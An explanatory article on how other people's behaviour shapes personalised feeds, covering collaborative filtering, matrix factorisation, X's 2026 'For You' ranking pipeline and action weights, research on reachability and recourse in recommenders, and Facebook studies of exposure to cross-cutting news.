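# How other people's behaviour limits individual control over personalised feeds

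## How other people's behaviour enters a personalised feed

A personalised feed is a list of posts, videos, songs or products that a platform selects and orders separately for each user. The home screens of X, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok are personalised feeds. Each platform holds far more material than anyone could look through, so software chooses what to show, usually by predicting what the user will watch, like or reply to. *Recommendations and User Agency* (Dean, Rich and Recht, 2019) reports that over 70% of YouTube views came from recommendations.

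A person's own record gives a platform very little evidence for predicting how they will react to items they haven't seen, because most people have reacted to only a tiny fraction of what the platform holds. Platforms fill the gap with other people's records, so what a person sees depends partly on what strangers did, sometimes only hours earlier.

*Exposure* means what a platform puts in front of a person, including posts they scroll past without clicking. *Pooled signals* are records of many people's behaviour, such as likes, watch time and follows, that a platform combines to decide what each of them sees. *Collaborative filtering* predicts what one person will like from the ratings or behaviour of other people. *Network-based ranking* chooses or orders items based on who is connected to whom and what those contacts did. Large platforms commonly use both methods in the same feed.

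### Ana and Ben

The simplest form of collaborative filtering finds the person whose ratings are most like the user's and recommends that person's favourites. Suppose a film service has two users and four films, which the users rate from 1 to 5.

| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 1 | not seen | not seen |
| Ben, at first | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Ben, after a change of mind | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

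Ana and Ben gave films A and B identical ratings, so Ben is Ana's closest match. Ben loved C and disliked D, so the service recommends C to Ana. Ben then rewatches C and D and swaps his ratings. The service now recommends D to Ana, although she has done nothing. She may not know that Ben exists, and nothing on her screen shows that his ratings changed.

Ana could edit her own ratings until the service matched her with somebody else, although this has limits. Without Ben's record, the service would have no grounds for preferring film C to film D or the reverse, because Ana has rated only A and B. The service's reliance on Ben's ratings lets him alter Ana's recommendations, but it also makes those recommendations possible.

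Real services dilute the influence of any one user like Ben. If the service averaged the ratings of 100 users who matched Ana equally well, one person's move from 5 to 1 on film C would lower her predicted rating by 0.04. If all 100 made the same change, it would fall by 4 points. A larger group therefore makes Ana less dependent on any particular stranger, but no less dependent on the group as a whole.

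### User vectors and item vectors

Searching for close matches gets clumsy with millions of users, most of whom have few rated items in common. A more compact method gives every user and every item a short list of numbers. The *user vector* stands for a person's tastes and the *item vector* for an item's traits. To predict a rating, the system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products:

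predicted rating = user vector × item vector = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …

If Ana's vector is (2, 0.5) and film C's is (2, 1), her predicted rating for C is 2 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. Film D's vector is (0.5, 2), so her predicted rating for D is 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, and the system recommends C. The entries in these vectors are whatever numbers make the predictions fit the ratings. Nobody labels them, though the first can be thought of as something like "character drama" and the second as "action".

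The fitting is where other people come in. In the standard method, matrix factorisation, the system takes all the ratings that all users have given and looks for the user vectors and item vectors that reproduce them best. As Dean and colleagues write it, with r for the actual rating that user u gave item i, the system minimises

Σ (r_ui − p_u · q_i)² + a penalty that keeps the numbers small,

where the sum runs over every user and everything each user has rated. The system therefore learns item vectors from everyone's data. If 10,000 people have rated film C, then 10,000 terms in that sum pull directly on C's vector, and none of them is Ana's, because she has not seen it. Were she to watch and rate it, she would add one term to the 10,000.

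Ana's own vector also depends on other people's ratings. To update it, the system holds the item vectors fixed and solves for the user vector that best reproduces her ratings. Suppose film A has the vector (2, 2), film B has the vector (0, 2), and we ignore the penalty. Ana's ratings of 5 for A and 1 for B give two equations, 2p₁ + 2p₂ = 5 and 2p₂ = 1, so her vector is (2, 0.5). If other people's ratings then shift film B's vector to (0, 1), Ana's ratings are still 5 and 1, but her vector becomes (1.5, 1). Her predicted rating for C drops from 4.5 to 4, and her predicted rating for D rises from 2 to 2.75.

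Matching Ana with Ben is an example of a neighbour method. Dean and colleagues treat neighbour methods and matrix factorisation as one class of linear models, which differ only in how they derive the two sets of vectors from the ratings. A rating can be a number of stars or a count of how many times a person plays a song. On social media, ratings are usually based on likes, replies and seconds of attention.

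### X's "For You" feed, stage by stage

X has published more of its working feed than any other large social network. It released code for its "For You" feed on January 20, 2026 (PPC Land, 2026), updated it on May 15, and followed with a larger release on August 13 that included the live system's numerical settings. The code is in a public repository belonging to xAI, which develops the Grok language models. In the May documentation there, xAI and X (2026) describe a sequence of steps that begins when a user requests the feed.

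**The user's record.** The system first fetches the user's recent engagement history (posts liked, answered and shared), mutual follows, and settings such as the list of followed accounts and topics. Nearly all of this comes from the user. The exception is mutual follows, because a follow becomes mutual only when the other person returns it.

**In-network posts** come from accounts the user follows. A component named Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from followed accounts. Although the user chose these accounts, the people behind them decide what to post and repost, and how often.

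**Out-of-network posts** come from accounts the user does not follow, and X finds them by vector similarity. One neural network turns the user's features and history into a user vector, and a second turns each post into an item vector. The system multiplies the vectors as in Ana's case and keeps the posts with the highest products. The history is the user's own, but other people supply the posts and the behaviour from which both networks learned to turn histories and posts into vectors. This design is common in the industry. Meta (2023) described it for Instagram's Explore page, where it replaced a method that used only the identifiers of users and posts.

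**Filters.** Before scoring, X removes posts the user has already seen, posts containing words the user has muted and posts by accounts the user has blocked. These filters apply the user's decisions directly. X also removes duplicates and old posts at this stage, under rules it sets itself. After scoring, it removes deleted posts and posts it has classed as spam or violent.

**Predictions.** A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, then estimates how likely the user is to take various actions on each remaining post, such as liking it, replying, reposting, clicking, lingering, following the author, muting, blocking or reporting. *Phoenix*, xAI's technical note on the model, lists its inputs. For the user, these are an identifier and a history of posts, authors and actions. For each candidate post, they are identifiers for the post and its author, and the part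 of the app where the post appears. The list does not include the post's text. *x-algo*, an independent developer's study of the May code, concludes that the ranker never processes the post itself and amounts to collaborative filtering over identifiers and engagement histories, while a separate Grok-based process judges content. If so, the ranker's predictions are based on how people have behaved towards that post, that author and others like them.

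X removed one kind of dependence by having its model score each candidate post without reference to the others. A post's score for a given user therefore doesn't vary with the rest of the batch, although its position on the screen still does.

These predictions may come to use more kinds of behaviour. In October 2026 Musk said that X was developing models that better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026), which called the effect on users' feeds uncertain. Even people who never like or reply would contribute data to such models, because they produce reading time just by reading.

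**The weighted sum.** The system multiplies each predicted probability by a fixed weight and adds the results:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian-language report on the August release, gives the weights. A like counts 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and copying the link 20. "Not interested" counts −43.2, muting the author −58.8 and a report −234. If a user has a 10% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying, a 0.2% chance of copying the link and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the score from these actions alone is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.04 − 0.0117, or about 0.128. X chose the weights, which are the same for every user. The probabilities are specific to the user, but the model that produces them was trained on everyone's behaviour.

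The weights in the August code multiply the chance that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of people who already have. Some readers took them to mean that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), and X's developers added a correction the next day. Reports are on average over a thousand times rarer than likes, so they need a large weight to have a noticeable effect.

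According to the comments in the code, as Antipov relates them, a reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly. If Ben reports a post, the predicted chance that Ana will report it rises to the extent that her behaviour resembles his. This works like the film example, except that a neural network does the matching. Nobody's report subtracts a fixed amount from the post's score in Ana's feed. The blog analysis *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that coordinated reports could still affect a post through the model's training or through moderation systems outside the formula.

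**Adjustments and selection.** X then applies rules to adjust the scores. Repeated posts by one author can be reduced to as little as a quarter of their score. Out-of-network posts keep 75%, which would lower the example above from 0.128 to about 0.096. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals* that X introduced a boost for posts from mutual follows in July. According to the interpretation in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the boost raises the weight on a predicted reply from 5 to 20 when a mutual follow writes an original post. This would raise the example's score from 0.128 to about 0.278. If the other person unfollowed Ana, the boost would disappear, again without any action on her part. Finally, the system sorts the posts by score and shows those at the top of the list.

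Twitter, as X was then called, had already published a similar weighted sum in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted at the time that the formula gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback, and took this as good news for users, who could improve their feeds by marking what they did not want. How well such controls work in practice is a question for experiments. In 2026, the source of the probabilities changed. X states that it has eliminated every hand-engineered feature and most hand-written rules, leaving the transformer to learn relevance from engagement. Patterns in pooled behaviour now determine what counts as relevant, which engineers had previously partly specified.

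That shift also limits what anyone can learn by reading the code. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers said the January release lacked the kind of transparency that would help them understand the platform. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a commentary from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, also criticised the unclear role of the Grok model in ranking. The August release addressed part of the objection by adding the weights and the code that trains the model. An outsider can now follow the procedure in some detail, but cannot easily trace a given probability back to the people whose behaviour produced it, because training spreads each person's influence across a very large set of numbers.

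### Three routes of dependence

Suppose Ben reposts a photograph on X. If Ana follows Ben, the repost can enter her pool of in-network posts. It also adds one to the number of people who have shared the photograph, and it becomes a training example that the model uses to adjust its predictions for people who behave like Ben. These three effects are worth considering separately because Ana's position is different in each.

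The first route is through the user's contacts. Ana can see whom she follows and can unfollow them, which gives her real but blunt control. She cannot decide what they post, whom they repost or whether they follow her back, all of which affect her feed under network-based ranking.

The second route is crowd popularity, which requires neither a connection between users nor similar tastes. In 2023, Meta listed "locally popular media" among the sources of candidates for Instagram's Explore page. The system could compile these in advance during quiet hours, before any particular user asked for a feed. Similarly, the full formula for predicting ratings in Dean and colleagues adds a number for each item to the product of the two vectors, which raises or lowers the item's predicted rating for all users alike. On X, popularity has a narrower role than people tend to assume, because the weighted sum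 contains no term for the number of likes a post has, but it does enter through a rule for newcomers. A post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, can qualify for a lift to around fifteenth place in a feed, so whether Ana sees it there depends on how many other people have already seen it.

The third route, and the hardest to notice, is the shared model. Even if a feed ignored contacts and popularity and took the user's own history as its only visible input, other people would still shape it, because the weights inside the model (the learned numbers, as distinct from X's published weights on actions) come from training on everyone's behaviour. In a demonstration that xAI supplies with *Phoenix*, the example user's history consists of three posts, one each about American football, basketball and ice hockey, which the user liked and lingered on. The released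 model uses this history to pick 200 posts out of roughly 537,000 about sports and rank them, with a probability for each kind of action. Three posts don't contain enough information to do this, so the rest comes from what the model learned from the engagement of X's users at large.

X says its ranker works by "understanding your engagement history". That fairly describes what goes into the model when Ana opens the app, but it leaves out how the model learned to connect her history with one post over another. The live version also trains continuously on new behaviour. If Ana stayed away from X for a month, that new behaviour would all come from other people, and her unchanged history could produce different predictions when she returned.

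## What a user can and cannot reach by changing their own ratings

Ana cannot control how Ben rates films, but she can change her own ratings. For matrix factorisation, researchers can work out fairly exactly how much this could change her recommendations, because the system computes her user vector from her ratings by a known formula. Dean and colleagues derived this result in 2019 and tested it on film and music data. Later researchers extended it to feeds that are partly random, to combinations of items and to newer kinds of model.

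### The reachability problem

An item is *reachable* for a user if some change in that user's own behaviour would cause the system to recommend it. Dean and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem. For user u and item i:

minimise cost(r; r_u) over all r in M(r_u), subject to i ∈ π(r)

Here r_u is the list of ratings the user has given, and r is an altered list. M(r_u) contains every altered list the service permits, and π(r) is the set of items the system would recommend in response to r. The cost measures how far the altered ratings depart from the real ones. If no permitted list leads the system to recommend item i, the problem has no solution and the item is out of this user's reach. Otherwise, the smallest departure that gets the item recommended measures how hard it is to reach.

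Dean and colleagues consider two ways a user can change their ratings. In a *history edit*, the user re-rates items they have already rated. In a *reaction*, the user keeps the old ratings and rates a new batch of items that the system has just shown.

*Recourse* is the share of unseen items that a given user can reach, and its difficulty is the average effort needed to reach them. *Availability* is the share of items that at least one possible user can reach. The remaining items are out of reach for everyone, whatever their tastes. An available film can still be out of Ana's reach if changing her scores for the films she has already rated would never lead to it.

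When a user's ratings change, the system recomputes the user vector:

p = (QᵀQ + λI)⁻¹ Qᵀr

Q is a table with one row for each item the user has rated, containing that item's vector. Qᵀr multiplies each vector by the user's rating and adds up the results. The part in brackets corrects for overlap between the rated items, where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the numbers small and I is the identity matrix. Ana chooses r and, by deciding what to rate, has some choice over which rows appear in Q, but the numbers in those rows come from everybody's ratings.

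In the earlier example, film A had the vector (2, 2) and film B the vector (0, 2). Ana's ratings of 5 and 1 gave her the vector (2, 0.5), and the system recommended film C. If she raises her rating of B from 1 to 4, her vector becomes (0.5, 2). Film C now scores 3 and film D scores 4.25, so the system recommends D. Ana can therefore reach film D with a three-star change, but she has to tell the service that she liked a film she disliked.

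### Which items can come first

Suppose a service recommends only the highest-scoring film, and its model has two dimensions and five films.

| Film | Item vector | Score for a user at (1, 1) | Score for a user at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | (−2, 0) | −2 | −2 |
| 4 | (0, −2) | −2 | 0 |
| 5, at first | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5, after other people's ratings move it | (1.5, 1.5) | 3 | 1.5 |

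In its original position, film 5 cannot come first for anyone, except in a tie of all five films for a user at exactly (0, 0). Its score for a user at (a, b) is half the sum of a and b, which is never more than the larger of the two. One of the other four films always scores twice the larger of a and b, ignoring their minus signs.

If the five vectors were pins on a board, a rubber band stretched around them would form a diamond with films 1 to 4 at its corners and film 5 inside. The region within the band is the *convex hull* of the vectors. Any item inside the hull is a weighted average of the corners. Film 5, for example, is three-eighths each of films 1 and 2 plus one-eighth each of films 3 and 4. Its score is the same weighted average of their scores, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. Each corner, by contrast, extends further than every other item in some direction, and a user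 vector pointing that way ranks it first. Dean and colleagues prove that when a system of this kind recommends one item, the available items are exactly the corners of the hull.

If other people's ratings shift film 5 to (1.5, 1.5), outside the old diamond, it scores 3 for a user at (1, 1), against 2 for the nearest rivals. It also becomes the top film for every user whose two numbers are both positive and within a factor of three of each other, even though none of these users has changed a rating. If the crowd's ratings later move the film back inside the diamond, no user can return it to first place by changing their own ratings. Such shifts usually happen because people rate films for their own reasons, though a group can also try to cause one on purpose.

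Two features of real services weaken this result. First, most services show several items at once. Even in its original position, film 5 comes second for a user at (1, 0), so that user would see it in a list of two. It would also top the list after the user watched film 1, if the service leaves out films already seen. Second, many models add a fixed bonus to each item's score. If film 5 had a bonus of 0.5 and the others had none, it would score 0.6 for a user at (0.1, 0.1), against 0.2 for films 1 and 2. An item inside the hull can therefore come first if its bonus is large enough, but the system also learns that bonus from everyone's ratings.

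### How many ratings it takes, and what they cost

Even when every item is available, a user can reach all of them only if their vector can move far enough in the right directions. To be able to move it anywhere in a model with d dimensions, the user must be able to change their ratings of d items whose vectors are linearly independent.

Suppose a user has rated only film 1, film 5 is in its original position, and the service records ratings relative to an average, so they can be negative. Film 1's vector lies along the horizontal axis, so changing its rating moves the user's vector only left or right. Film 5 ranks first among the four unseen films when the user's vector points right, and film 3 ranks first when it points left. The user can't bring film 2 or film 4 to the top, so their recourse is 50%. If the user also rates film 2, their vector can move anywhere in the plane, and they can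 reach all three remaining films. Rating film 3 instead would not help, because its vector lies on the same horizontal line as film 1's.

Dean and colleagues show that in a model with d dimensions, d independent ratings are enough for full recourse if every item is available and ratings can take any value. With fewer, a user may still be able to reach everything, but this isn't guaranteed. The models they tested had between 16 and 512 dimensions, so the guarantee requires 512 independent ratings in the largest. Real rating scales reduce recourse further because they stop at 1 and 5 and often allow only whole stars.

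They also derive an upper limit on the difficulty of recourse:

difficulty ≤ ‖B†‖ × average distance from the user's vector to the vectors of the items they can reach

The matrix B converts changes in ratings into movement of the user vector, and ‖B†‖ is the largest change in ratings that one unit of movement can require. ‖B†‖ is high when the films a user can re-rate are very alike, because those films give the system little evidence about other directions, and the penalty λ then limits how far the vector moves in those directions. With λ = 1, a user can move one unit upwards by changing their rating of a film at (0, 2) by 2.5 points. For a film at (0, 0.2), the same move requires a change of 5.2 points, but a scale from 1 to 5 allows a change of at most 4.

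Because the formula uses the average distance, a user with isolated tastes, whose vector lies far from most films, may have to change their ratings a great deal to reach them. The formula gives only an upper limit, so it does not prove that every such user must change their ratings more than others do. But that limit depends on where the films lie, which other people's ratings determine.

Services that ask new users to rate a starter set of films usually pick the films that reveal the most about a person's taste. Dean and colleagues suggest also using this analysis to compare candidate sets by how much control the resulting ratings would give the user.

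### The MovieLens audit

MovieLens is an online film recommender whose published ratings are a standard benchmark. Dean and colleagues trained matrix factorisation models on a version with about 10 million ratings of 10,681 films by 71,567 users and measured how many films each model made available.

An exact check is impractical for lists of several films, because the number of conditions grows as the number of films raised to the power of the list's length. The researchers therefore used a simpler test, which checks whether each film would make the list of a user located at the film's own vector. A film that passes is certainly available, but one that fails may be available too, so the results are lower bounds on how many films are available. For example, film 5 in its original position fails the test for a list of two, because a user at (0.5, 0.5) scores it 0.5 and scores films 1 and 2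 at 1 each. But it comes second for the user at (1, 0).

With 16 dimensions, the bound on availability was about 60% for users who had seen fewer than 100 films. With 256 or 512 dimensions, it was about 99%, even for the shortest lists. A second audit, using Last.fm listening data on 23,835 artists, showed the same pattern more strongly, with even fewer artists passing in the small models.

*Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems* (Ohsaka and Togashi, 2023) shows that the number of dimensions in a model limits the rankings it can produce. A model with one dimension can produce only two, most popular first or least popular first. The maximum number of rankings grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. This applies to any model that scores items by multiplying a user vector by an item vector, even if neural networks produce the vectors.

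The films that failed the MovieLens test had fewer ratings and lower average ratings than those that passed, although the two groups overlapped. Dean and colleagues warned that this pattern could reinforce itself, since films that the system never recommends attract few new ratings. Ohsaka and Togashi simulated such a loop by repeatedly retraining models on the responses to their own recommendations. On a large music dataset, a model with 64 dimensions kept gathering data on a small proportion of the songs, while larger models gathered data on many more.

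Dean and colleagues measured recourse for 100 random users and the 1,000 most-rated films. When users could edit their whole history, recourse rose quickly with the number of films they had rated and then levelled off. It levelled off early in small models, while large models eventually offered more recourse, but only to users with long histories.

By contrast, a user who could rate only five new films had more recourse in a small model than in a large one, because five ratings cover a larger share of a small model's dimensions. Longer histories now slightly reduced recourse, because the old ratings were fixed and limited how far the user's vector could move. At every model size, rating five random films gave slightly more recourse than rating the five with the highest predicted ratings. This is probably because a person's top picks resemble one another, so rating them moves the vector in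 fewer directions.

These figures probably overstate users' recourse, as Dean and colleagues acknowledge. Their analysis left out the less popular films, which are harder to reach, and allowed users to give any rating between 0 and 5, such as 3.72.

### Adding chance

Many services choose partly at random, so that a high-scoring item is likely to appear but not certain to. Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, replace the yes-or-no question with a probability. They ask for the highest chance of seeing item i that a user can achieve by changing their ratings. The system they study selects items by this rule:

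probability of item i = e^(β × score of i) ÷ Σ e^(β × score of j)

where the sum runs over all the items it could recommend. A low β gives nearly random choices, and a high β nearly always gives the top scorer.

For the user at (1, 1) in the table, film 5 in its original position has a 15% chance of appearing when β is 1 and a 0.3% chance when β is 5. After other people's ratings move it to (1.5, 1.5), the chances rise to 57% and 99%. Randomness therefore gives films inside the hull some exposure, but it gives the user no control over that exposure and weakens their control over other films. In tests on a smaller MovieLens dataset, more random selection gave more films a better-than-chance probability of appearing, while less random selection let users raise a small number of films to a high probability.

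Curmei and colleagues measured the correlation between a film's average rating and its probability of being recommended, before and after users did their best to promote it. In matrix factorisation, the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.57. In a neighbour method that matches similar films, it fell only from 0.95 to 0.94, so the system would favour highly rated films whatever users did. Reacting to the next recommended films was also nearly useless in that method, because those films were close neighbours of one another. Re-rating old films worked better, and Curmei and colleagues suggest that a service could invite users to do so in a sidebar.

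The most encouraging result is that a model can make every item reachable without losing any accuracy. The method adds one more number to each vector. For users this number starts at 0, so every prediction stays the same. For items, it is set so that all the vectors have the same length. Films 1 to 4 already have length 2 and get a 0, while film 5 becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1.87). All five now lie on a sphere, so each is a corner of the hull. A user who can move to (0, 0, 1) scores film 5 at 1.87 and the rest at 0. To move there, the user needs more suitable ratings than the original number of dimensions.

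Many current systems scale their item vectors to equal length, including the part of X's "For You" feed that finds out-of-network posts. In such a system, the hull does not keep any item with a distinct vector out of first place. Users are limited instead by how far they can move their own vectors.

### Tastes that rarely go together

A user may be able to reach each of two films separately but not both together. In the table, film 1 comes first for some users and film 3 for others. But for a user at (a, b), film 1 scores 2a and film 3 scores −2a, so when one scores high the other scores low. Whenever either film comes first, another film takes second place, even if the user loves films 1 and 3 equally.

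Guo, Krauth and colleagues (2021) call this stereotyping in *The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems*. If most people who like one item dislike another, the model places the two far apart, and a single user vector cannot be close to both. The system then treats anyone who likes one as disliking the other, even when their own ratings show that they like both. The geometry is the same as before, except that the hull encloses the sums of each pair's item vectors. A pair can fill the top two places only if its sum is a corner of this hull. Films 1 and 3 add up to (0, 0), the centre of the hull, so they cannot fill the top two places together.

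To see who loses most, Guo and colleagues simulated 20,000 users and 500 items in five topics. A fifth of the users belonged to a minority who liked both a minority topic and one of the mainstream topics. Based on their true tastes, about 45% of their top-two recommendations should have come from the minority topic. With the trained model, over 99% did, and it never showed any of these users both topics together. Guo and colleagues also constructed artificial users who liked one minority item, one mainstream item and nothing else. The model recommended both items to only about 35% of them.

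Among the 400 most popular films on MovieLens, the system recommended only 8.1% of the possible pairs together to any user, although 89% of the films could appear individually. That gap is hard to interpret, because nobody knows the users' true tastes and many pairs may have appealed to no one. A separate simulation with randomly generated tastes gave a smaller, more reliable estimate of the loss. A perfect recommender would have shown 53.5% of pairs, and the standard model showed 35.7%.

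As a remedy, they propose giving each user several vectors and scoring each item by whichever vector suits it best. If a user has at least as many vectors as the list has places, any set of individually reachable items can appear together. Simply making the model larger did not help in their tests, at least with standard training.

Search engines that compare vectors face a related limit. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many dimensions a system needs for every possible set of documents of a given size to have a query that returns it by a clear margin. With a million documents, that takes at least 52 dimensions for sets of 10 and at least 3,296 for sets of 1,000, which is more than web-scale search normally uses. Nobody would want most of those sets, so these numbers matter less for feeds than Guo and colleagues'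 finding that the missing combinations affect people with unusual pairs of interests.

### Longer time spans and newer models

Dean and colleagues' analysis covers a single round of recommendations, keeps the item vectors fixed and assumes that the user vector depends linearly on the ratings. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, relaxed all three assumptions, though not all at once. They measured reachability over up to five rounds and included a recurrent neural network, which reads a user's ratings in sequence. They also measured *instability*, the most that one user's recommendations can change when another user alters their own ratings. For matrix factorisation, the instability calculation keeps the user vectors fixed and lets the item vectors change, so it captures the influence of other users that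 Dean and colleagues' analysis leaves out.

More rounds gave users more reach, but also gave other people more influence over them. In matrix factorisation, most pairs of users had an instability close to either 0 or 1, meaning that one user could change almost nothing or almost everything for the other. The recurrent network had no cluster of pairs near 1, but its users could reach less by changing their own ratings.

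Transformers have since become the usual choice for predicting what a user will want next. According to *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026), leading transformer recommenders still finish by multiplying one user vector by each item vector. The hull result therefore still applies at that step. Without item bonuses, an item inside the hull of the others cannot come first, whatever network produced the user vector. The guarantee about d independent ratings does not apply, because a transformer's user vector is not a linear function of the user's history. Some newer designs avoid the limits of a single vector. *RecRec* (2026) notes that certain recommenders now keep a set of interest vectors for each user, much as Guo and colleagues proposed.

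With models like these, researchers usually have to test reachability by trial and error. In *Can We Steer the Black-Box?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) used language models to simulate users trying to steer five recommenders, including a transformer and a small language model. The simulated users could change the general direction of a feed, and those with an established taste opposed to the target did so after about nine rounds. Finding particular items was much harder. After 200 rounds, the 26 simulated users of the best method had together found only about 55% of the target items, so one person would probably find less. After 20 rounds, that method had found 6.8% of the 44 film noir titles and 19.6% of the war films. Rarity does not fully explain the low share of film noir, since the method found just 6.4% of the 471 romances.

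Unlike the hull argument, a failed search of this kind cannot prove that an item is unreachable. A better strategy might have passed the 55% plateau, which Zhou and colleagues read as a strict upper bound.

Generative recommenders present a different obstacle. These models give each item a short code and write out the code of the next recommendation piece by piece, keeping only the most promising partial codes at each step. *ReSID* (Zou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that kept 20 partial codes. When users went on to choose a rare item, the system had discarded its code by the last step in 90% of cases, compared with 59% for popular items. The paper did not test whether users could prevent this by behaving differently, but the losses show that an item can drop out because the search is too narrow, with no convex hull involved. A redesigned version, now running in a live recommender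 at Alibaba's international e-commerce group, raised the share of exposure going to less popular items by 4%.

Large services also run several retrieval methods side by side before ranking, so an item has to get through more than one model. *FunnelAudit* (2026) traces why one such system left *Mary Poppins* out of a user's top ten. Switching off the suspected retrieval method made no difference until the auditors also changed another part of the system, and then the film appeared. A user in that position could have a vector that suits the film perfectly and still not see it.

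The hardest gap to close is between what a user could do and what anyone is likely to do. Curmei and colleagues note that their best case assumes a user who fully knows the model's internal structure. Ana would have to know that praising film B leads to film D and be willing to give false ratings. Dean and colleagues caution that if the cost term in their formula does not match real behaviour, an audit could make an unfair system look fair. High recourse is therefore weak evidence of what people manage in practice, which has to be tested in experiments with real feed controls. Low recourse is more informative if it comes from an exact calculation, because it means that even a perfectly informed user would fail.

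Letting people say what they want is one way to narrow the gap. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) adapts the reachability test to plain-language requests such as "Movies with inclement weather". It picks two MovieLens users at random and measures how easily such requests can make one user's recommendations resemble the other's. With a request like this, Ana can tell the system what she could otherwise convey only by re-rating films, and she does not have to pretend to like film B.

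## How much of what people see comes from contacts and crowds

Reachability calculations estimate how far users could change their feeds by behaving differently, but not how much other people have already shaped those feeds. Measuring that influence requires records of what real users were shown, which platforms rarely release. Much of the evidence therefore comes from platform employees with access to the logs, or from outsiders who have found ways to work without them.

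### From friends' posts to clicks on Facebook

*Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015), the best-known early study, tracked news links from what friends shared, to what the ranking algorithm displayed, to what users clicked. It used six months of logs, from July 2014 to January 2015, for 10.1 million US users who gave a political affiliation in their profiles. The researchers kept 226,000 links to "hard" news, such as politics and world affairs, and scored each story by the average affiliation of the people who shared it. They counted a story as cross-cutting for a viewer if it leaned towards the other side.

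In about 3.8 billion cases, a user's friend had shared one of these stories. The story appeared on the user's screen in 903 million of those cases, and the user clicked on it in 59 million. Friends' sharing supplied everything in the dataset, but ranking, how often people visited and how far they scrolled determined which quarter of it they saw.

Bakshy and colleagues then calculated how much of the news at each stage was cross-cutting. After ranking, a cross-cutting story was 8% less likely than an agreeable one to appear in a liberal's feed, and 5% less likely in a conservative's. Once it appeared, liberals were 6% less likely to click on it and conservatives 17% less likely. The last two columns below apply those percentages to the friends' shares.

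| Cross-cutting share of hard news | From random users | From friends | Shown after ranking | Clicked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 45% | 24% | about 22% | about 21% |
| Conservatives | 40% | 35% | about 34% | about 30% |

The largest drop for liberals, 21 percentage points, comes from having friends who share different news from the average user. For conservatives, that drop is only 5 points, about the same as the drop from their own clicking.

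Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choices limited exposure to opposing views more than Facebook's ranking algorithm did. Their figures support this for conservatives but not for liberals, for whom ranking had the slightly larger effect. Treating clicks as a limit on exposure is also awkward, because people click on a story only after it appears on their screen. Their clicks affect what they see only later, when Facebook uses them to rank new stories.

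The friends column also doesn't measure personal choice alone. Messing, one of the three researchers, acknowledged in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023) that their emphasis on choice had ignored the possible influence of Facebook's friend recommendations. All three worked for Facebook. The sample was also unusual. According to a follow-up note, *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), only 25% of active US adults on Facebook stated an identifiable ideology, and they used the site more than others did.

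A much larger study of the 2020 US election, *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón and colleagues, 2023), used aggregated data on 208 million US users. It measured segregation with an index that is 0 when liberals and conservatives get all their news from the same source and 1 when their sources don't overlap at all. Segregation was high, and the researchers reported that it was higher in the news users saw than in the news they could have seen, and higher still in the news they engaged with.

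Researchers have disputed what happens in the step from possible to actual exposure, where ranking operates. The index can be calculated with either websites or articles as the sources. If conservatives read only one article in a newspaper and liberals read only another, the index is 0 by website and 1 by article. Messing (2023) pointed out in a letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*, that the index rose after ranking in the website figures but not in the article figures for the whole sample.

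González-Bailón and her co-author David Lazer replied that the overall figure hid opposite effects. Ranking raised segregation among posts from users and Pages (the public profiles of businesses, media outlets and celebrities) and greatly lowered it among posts from groups. They also noted that a different measure, how far audiences clustered at the two political extremes, rose after ranking in both sets of figures. On this evidence, it is too strong to claim either that ranking raised segregation for all types of post or that it made no difference.

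Lazer told Northeastern Global News, in *Democrats and Republicans consume very different news content on Facebook, researcher says*, that news from Pages and groups was much more segregated than news from friends. He suggested that people stay connected to friends they disagree with because they are friends, but have no such reason to follow a Page they disagree with.

Meta employees ran the analyses, as CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook* explains, and the academics did not handle the raw user data, although an independent observer documented the process. Facebook's suggestions of friends, Pages and groups had already shaped the pool of news that users "could have seen", so that pool cannot show what people would see without algorithms.

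### Friends supply less of the feed than they did

These studies describe Facebook when it relied heavily on in-network posts. In 2021, Facebook's *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* said that posts from family and friends made up 57% of what people saw. For the last quarter of that year, according to The Cryptonomist, Meta attributed 86.8% of US feed views to friends, joined groups and followed Pages combined, and 10.7% to recommendations from elsewhere. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026) gives an in-network share of 48.1% for the first quarter of 2026. If that figure covers the same three sources, as seems likely, the in-network share fell by almost 39 percentage points in a little over four years.

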